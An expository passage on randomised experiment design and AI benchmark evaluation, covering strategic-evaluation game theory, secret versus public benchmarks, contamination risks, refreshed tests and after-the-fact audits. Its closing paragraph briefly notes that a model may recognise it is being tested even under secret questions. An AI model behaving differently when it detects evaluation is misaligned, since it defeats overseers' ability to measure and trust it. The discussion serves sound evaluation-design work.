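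Their proof assumes that, for every fixed assignment, someone in the audience holds a belief of this kind. The belief is extreme because it treats results from patients who took the tablet as no evidence about similar patients who didn't. An audience that assumes similar patients respond alike would find a well-balanced fixed design much more convincing.

Kasy also has a worst-case version of his argument, and it still favours fixed designs. It differs from Banerjee and colleagues' argument in when the critic chooses an objection. Suppose two assignments are possible, A and B. Under one belief, A has an expected error of 10 and B has none, and under another belief the errors are reversed. Kasy takes the worst case for each assignment after the draw, so the error is 10 whichever comes up. Banerjee and colleagues have the critic settle on a belief before the draw, so a coin toss between A and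 B has an expected error of 5. Both calculations are right, and which one applies depends on whether critics may choose their objections after seeing the draw.

Real referees do some of each, since they can see afterwards that one group happened to be older. Researchers can reduce the risk of such an imbalance by *rerandomising*, or drawing several assignments and keeping the most balanced. Kasy calculates that the best of 500 random assignments has more than a 99% chance of beating 99% of all possible ones. Banerjee and colleagues find that protection against sceptics weakens only slowly as the number of draws increases. But a researcher who keeps drawing until the balance is perfect effectively has a fixed design and loses that protection.

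These results match much of what people do. Scientists and drug companies have to persuade others, and they randomise. Banerjee and colleagues contrast them with the head of a private firm who has few data points and only herself to convince, and so does better to choose each test case deliberately. But the sceptic in their model only doubts the result and doesn't act on the assignment. Recruiters can act on it, so even a researcher with complete faith in her prior has a reason to keep the next allocation unpredictable.

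### Rewarding work on unannounced tasks

A developer who knows which tasks are on a benchmark can raise a model's score by working only on those tasks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then builds the model with the highest expected score. The evaluator wants the best average performance across all the tasks that matter, each weighted by its importance to society, but knows only some of them.

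If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can then guarantee the best model for society. They do this by adding an important task, outside the set, on which a different model would do best. The proof shows that a loss is possible but not that it is large. If training on the published tasks also improves the model on the others, the loss may be very small.

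They propose scoring the model on a single task, which the evaluator draws at random once the model is finished. A developer that cares only about the average result will then maximise its expected score, given its own beliefs about which tasks might come up. Suppose programming, mathematics, translation and medical advice are equally important, but the evaluator has tests only for programming and mathematics. The developer works on just those two if the evaluator publishes the tests, but on all four if the tests are secret and it thinks each subject is equally likely to come up.

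This is partly a bluff. The evaluator couldn't have tested translation or medical advice, and the developer works on them only because it doesn't know that. A leak of the list of subjects would end the benefit, even if no questions leaked.

Truong and colleagues also put a limit of 4*Bd* on how much society can lose. Here *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one task, and *d* is the share of weight that would have to move for the developer's beliefs about the chances of being tested on each task to match the tasks' true importance. If two tasks matter equally and the developer thinks the chances of being tested on them are 70% and 30%, *d* is 0.2.

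With scores from 0 to 100, that limit is 80 points when *d* is 0.2. The loss cannot exceed *B* in any case, because society's measure is an average of task scores and no two models can differ by more than *B* on any task. The limit is therefore informative only when *d* is below 1/4.

A more careful proof halves the limit to 2*Bd*. Under the developer's beliefs, the model it chose does at least as well as the one best for society. The gap between the two models on any task lies between −*B* and *B*, so moving a share *d* of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average gap by at most 2*Bd*. The new limit is informative up to a distance of 1/2. In the example with four subjects, a developer who knew that only programming and mathematics would come up would be at exactly that distance.

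The model leaves out the cost of effort, since the developer has a fixed capacity and only chooses how to divide it. That cost can make a restaurant kitchen dirtier under random inspections than under announced ones. Suppose cleaning costs £40 a day, an inspector comes once every 20 days, and the fine for a dirty kitchen is £500. If the inspector announces the date, the staff clean on that day and avoid the fine. If the date is random, a day's cleaning saves only £500/20 = £25 on average, so they don't clean at all. The inspector correctly fails the kitchen, but it is now clean on 0 days out of 20 instead of 1. The fine would have to exceed £800 to make daily cleaning worthwhile under random visits.

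The single draw can also reward specialists when developers care about their rank. Suppose nine models score 70 on every task, while a tenth scores 90 on half the tasks and 40 on the rest. The tenth has the lowest average, 65, but comes first in half of all draws. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard may well prefer to build the tenth. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models developers who compete for rank and can each inflate their scores by training for the benchmark.

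### Ten tasks or fifty

A score on one task is also very noisy. Averaging over *k* tasks reduces the variance to roughly 1/*k* of the variance for one task, as long as the evaluator draws from a pool of many more than *k* tasks. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 points for one task, about 9.5 for ten and about 4.2 for fifty.

However, every task the evaluator uses tells the developer something about what it tends to test. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator reveals its chosen tasks after each round. Once it has revealed *m* of the *N* tasks that exist, the limit on the loss is

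4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*)

With *N* = 1,000 and ten tasks per round, the evaluator has revealed 50 tasks after five rounds, and the limit is 0.19*B*. With fifty per round, it has revealed 250, and the limit is 0.80*B*. Using fifty tasks instead of ten cuts the standard error by more than half but makes the limit about four times as high. The limit also stops being informative sooner, because it exceeds *B* in the seventh round rather than the 34th.

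This formula depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know every task that exists, start with beliefs that match the tasks' true importance, and update them by Bayes' rule. It must also update slowly. In the proof, the initial beliefs carry as much weight as *N* observations, so a developer that has seen one task out of 1,000 barely adjusts. The theorem as stated gives them the weight of a single observation. After seeing one task, such a developer would be halfway to believing that it was the only one in use, and after ten tasks the limit would be about 3.6*B*, too high to constrain anything. The proof also assumes that all tasks matter equally, which the theorem as stated doesn't. These faults lie more in the theorem's statement than in the idea, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

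Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks that drew on those skills in different proportions. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight, so putting more into one skill left less for the others.

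When the developer knew about all the skills and had enough sample tasks to practise on, random testing led it close to the best model for society. Publishing a fixed set of tasks didn't, however large the set. Over 200 rounds, the loss under random testing grew steadily, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. The questions and answers were real, but the developer was a formula that behaved as the theory requires. The simulation therefore shows that the theory works on a realistic pool of tasks, but not whether companies would react the same way.

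The paper carries the header of the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine-learning research, but its acceptance there is unconfirmed.

### Secrecy, several measures and late choices

The evaluator in this game uses both secrecy and a random draw. Manheim discusses these and two other precautions for people who design measures for schools, companies or governments.

Secrecy works best the first time a measure is used, because people can work out from their rewards what earned them. They can also see what is being measured if the organiser has to collect data openly, for example by giving a test. The officials who run the scheme may also leak details, especially if their own superiors judge them by the same results. Schools deal with this by writing new exam questions each year, although students who know the usual types of question keep an advantage.

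Randomising the weights of several known measures reduces the benefit of gaming any one of them, but the weights then no longer reflect what the organiser most wants, and people may find the result arbitrary. An organiser can also assign different measures to different groups at random, which turns the scheme into an experiment on which measure works best.

Using several measures also reduces the damage from leaving out things that matter. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science counts for nothing, and even a crude measure of science would give the school some reason to keep teaching it. But each new measure can also be gamed. Adding more exams doesn't stop students from cheating, for example, because they can cheat in the new ones too.

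The remaining option is to settle part of the scoring after the results are in. An organiser can warn people that it will discard any measure that turns out to have been gamed, or give it little weight. Clinical trials are registered to prevent this kind of late choice, because an analyst who wants the drug to succeed will choose the outcome on which it did best. An organiser with no favourite has no such motive. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the scoring open and giving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved. He also suggests fixing in advance a random procedure that will make the choice, so that nobody has to trust the organiser's judgement.

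In 2018 the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied when an employer should be deliberately vague in this way. The employer they analysed tells a worker that chance will decide which of two sets of weights determines her pay. According to the summary by Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, this can beat the best transparent scheme, but only if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily to her.

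Suppose a worker has ten hours and can handle 10 calls or write 8 reports an hour. If the employer pays £1 for each call or report, she handles 100 calls and writes no reports. The employer could pay more for reports, but he doesn't know how much more because he doesn't know which task she finds easier. If he says that a coin toss will decide whether he pays for calls or for reports, spending all her time on calls earns her £100 or nothing. Splitting her time to complete about 44 of each earns her £44 for certain. The gamble is worth £50 on average, so a worker indifferent to risk would still choose calls, but a cautious one would do both jobs.

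It is unclear whether AI developers are cautious in this sense. A company whose product launch depends on one evaluation may be, but one that profits only from coming first has a reason to take risks. In Truong and colleagues' game, the developer cares only about its average score, so the game relies on the developer's mistaken or uncertain beliefs about what the evaluator can test rather than on caution.

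### What outsiders lose

Secret tests are hard to check. Engineers could read the SWE-bench tasks and argue about them, which helped OpenAI find that many of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Only the owner of a secret benchmark could find such faults, so a developer with a low score couldn't tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* suggests a compromise in which the organiser keeps the questions and answers private but publishes the design: what the test is supposed to measure, how it is scored, and the evidence that the scores mean what the organiser claims. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its questions are confidential, but its specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades are public. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face-recognition software on images that it withholds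 from the companies, while publishing its procedures and detailed results. Outsiders cannot check individual questions in either case. An organiser who replaces the questions regularly can also publish the old ones so that critics can examine them.

Keeping questions private is also harder for AI than for people. A student leaves an exam with only what she remembers, but an evaluator usually tests a commercial model by sending the questions to the company's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the company could record the questions, which could then end up in later training data. Contamination is therefore possible even with a benchmark that nobody has released, although an event description from the machine-learning conference ICLR claims that such a benchmark makes it "impossible by design". An evaluator can prevent it by running the model on computers that the developer can't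 monitor, if the developer agrees to hand the model over, or by using each question once.

A random draw of tasks also adds luck to the result, and a developer who loses a contract because of an unlucky draw has a fair complaint. The evaluator can reduce the luck without revealing more tasks by scoring every model on the same draw. Suppose each model's score on ten tasks has a standard error of 9.5 points. With separate draws, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 13.4 points. If both models take the same ten tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it falls to about 6.7. The evaluator can measure the remaining luck, but nobody knows how much preparation has raised a score on a public test.

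A secret test requires people to trust whoever keeps it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was mostly private, and mathematicians wrote it to resist memorisation. OpenAI helped to pay for it and also had access to problems. When that access was later disclosed, critics questioned the company's advantage over rivals. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its scores were too high, but other developers couldn't rule that out, and they had been competing without knowing about the access.

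Truong and colleagues cite OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath as a sign that developers are well informed about what needs measuring. Their argument for secrecy is stronger when developers know about many important tasks, but it fails if a developer knows which of those tasks the evaluator has. A developer that pays for a benchmark can gain both kinds of knowledge.

Even if the questions stay secret, a sponsor can encourage the organiser to include more of what its models do well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this as an investment, in which a company gains more from trying to influence the design when a high score is worth more and the design is easier to influence. The argument is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens. Publishing the design would let rivals see such a bias, and publishing who paid and who has access would let them judge the risk.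 The organiser could also draw the tasks by a procedure it has publicly fixed in advance, which would stop it from choosing tasks to favour a particular company.

The objection I find hardest to answer would be that of a person, so it matters who is being judged.

Patients turned away from a trial by a hidden entry threshold, or teachers paid according to a secret formula, can't argue that the rule is wrong or was misapplied. Manheim notes that public authorities have a particular duty to be fair, and that secrecy undermines trust even when it stops gaming. Publishing the rule but hiding the random draw avoids much of this problem. Students accept not seeing exam questions in advance, provided they know the syllabus and can appeal against their marks. A company has a weaker claim than a patient or a teacher, but an evaluator can still let it challenge individual questions in confidence after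 the test.

### Refreshed tests

An evaluator can publish its questions and still make them hard to game by replacing them often. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month from recent material. The LLMEval project takes questions from sources that aren't public, such as university homework and exam papers. Replacement makes what a developer has learned from earlier scores less useful, as the Ladder does by limiting how much each submission reveals.

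Using new questions in each month's test prevents developers from memorising answers, but they can still concentrate on the kinds of question that recur. Truong and colleagues therefore distinguish between replacing questions and widening the range of tasks. In their model, the evaluator finds a neglected kind of task in each round, perhaps because users complained about it, and gives tasks like it a share ρ of the test. If ρ is 0.1, the original mix makes up 35% of the test after ten rounds. In the simulation, adding new kinds of task in this way made the loss from leaked information rise at first and then fall. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely added new kinds.

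They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which minimises the sum of the score's variance and an upper bound on the long-run loss. With 1,000 tasks in total, ρ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best number is about 3. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, it is about 43, because the variance increases with the square of the scale and the bound doesn't. If they are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, it is as many as possible. The formula therefore can't replace a judgement about how much noise is acceptable in return for a broader model.

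Refreshing a test takes a lot of work. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. Refreshing a test also makes scores hard to compare over time. If last month's best model scored 70 and this month's scores 74 on new questions, the new questions may be easier. The evaluator can check by running the old model on them. If it now scores 72, easier questions account for 2 of the 4 points and only the other 2 are progress.

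### Audits after the fact

Another defence is to score everyone by a public rule and then investigate a few at random. The random selection doesn't affect the scores, and anyone accused can see the evidence and reply. For instance, an auditor might give the selected models a new set of similar questions and ask their developers to explain any large drop in score.

Whether the threat of an audit deters gaming depends on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose that an inflated score is worth £1 million to a developer, that auditors check one model in ten, and that they detect half of the inflated scores they check. The chance of getting caught is 5%, so the penalty has to exceed £20 million to make inflating a score unprofitable on average. If the only penalty is a corrected score, a developer loses little by taking the risk.

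There is little direct evidence on how much audits deter gaming in either field. The cancer investigators who knew that a blinded panel would read the same scans showed no overall optimism, but they may have been honest anyway. COMPare checked trial papers against their plans and wrote to the journals about every discrepancy, but two of the five published none of its letters, which would have given researchers who saw this little reason to fear the next audit.

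Even if a test's questions are secret or chosen at random, a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Auditors can avoid this by picking conversations at random from the records of ordinary use, because there is then no separate test to recognise. However, they would need access to private conversations, and rare kinds of misbehaviour might not appear in the sample.
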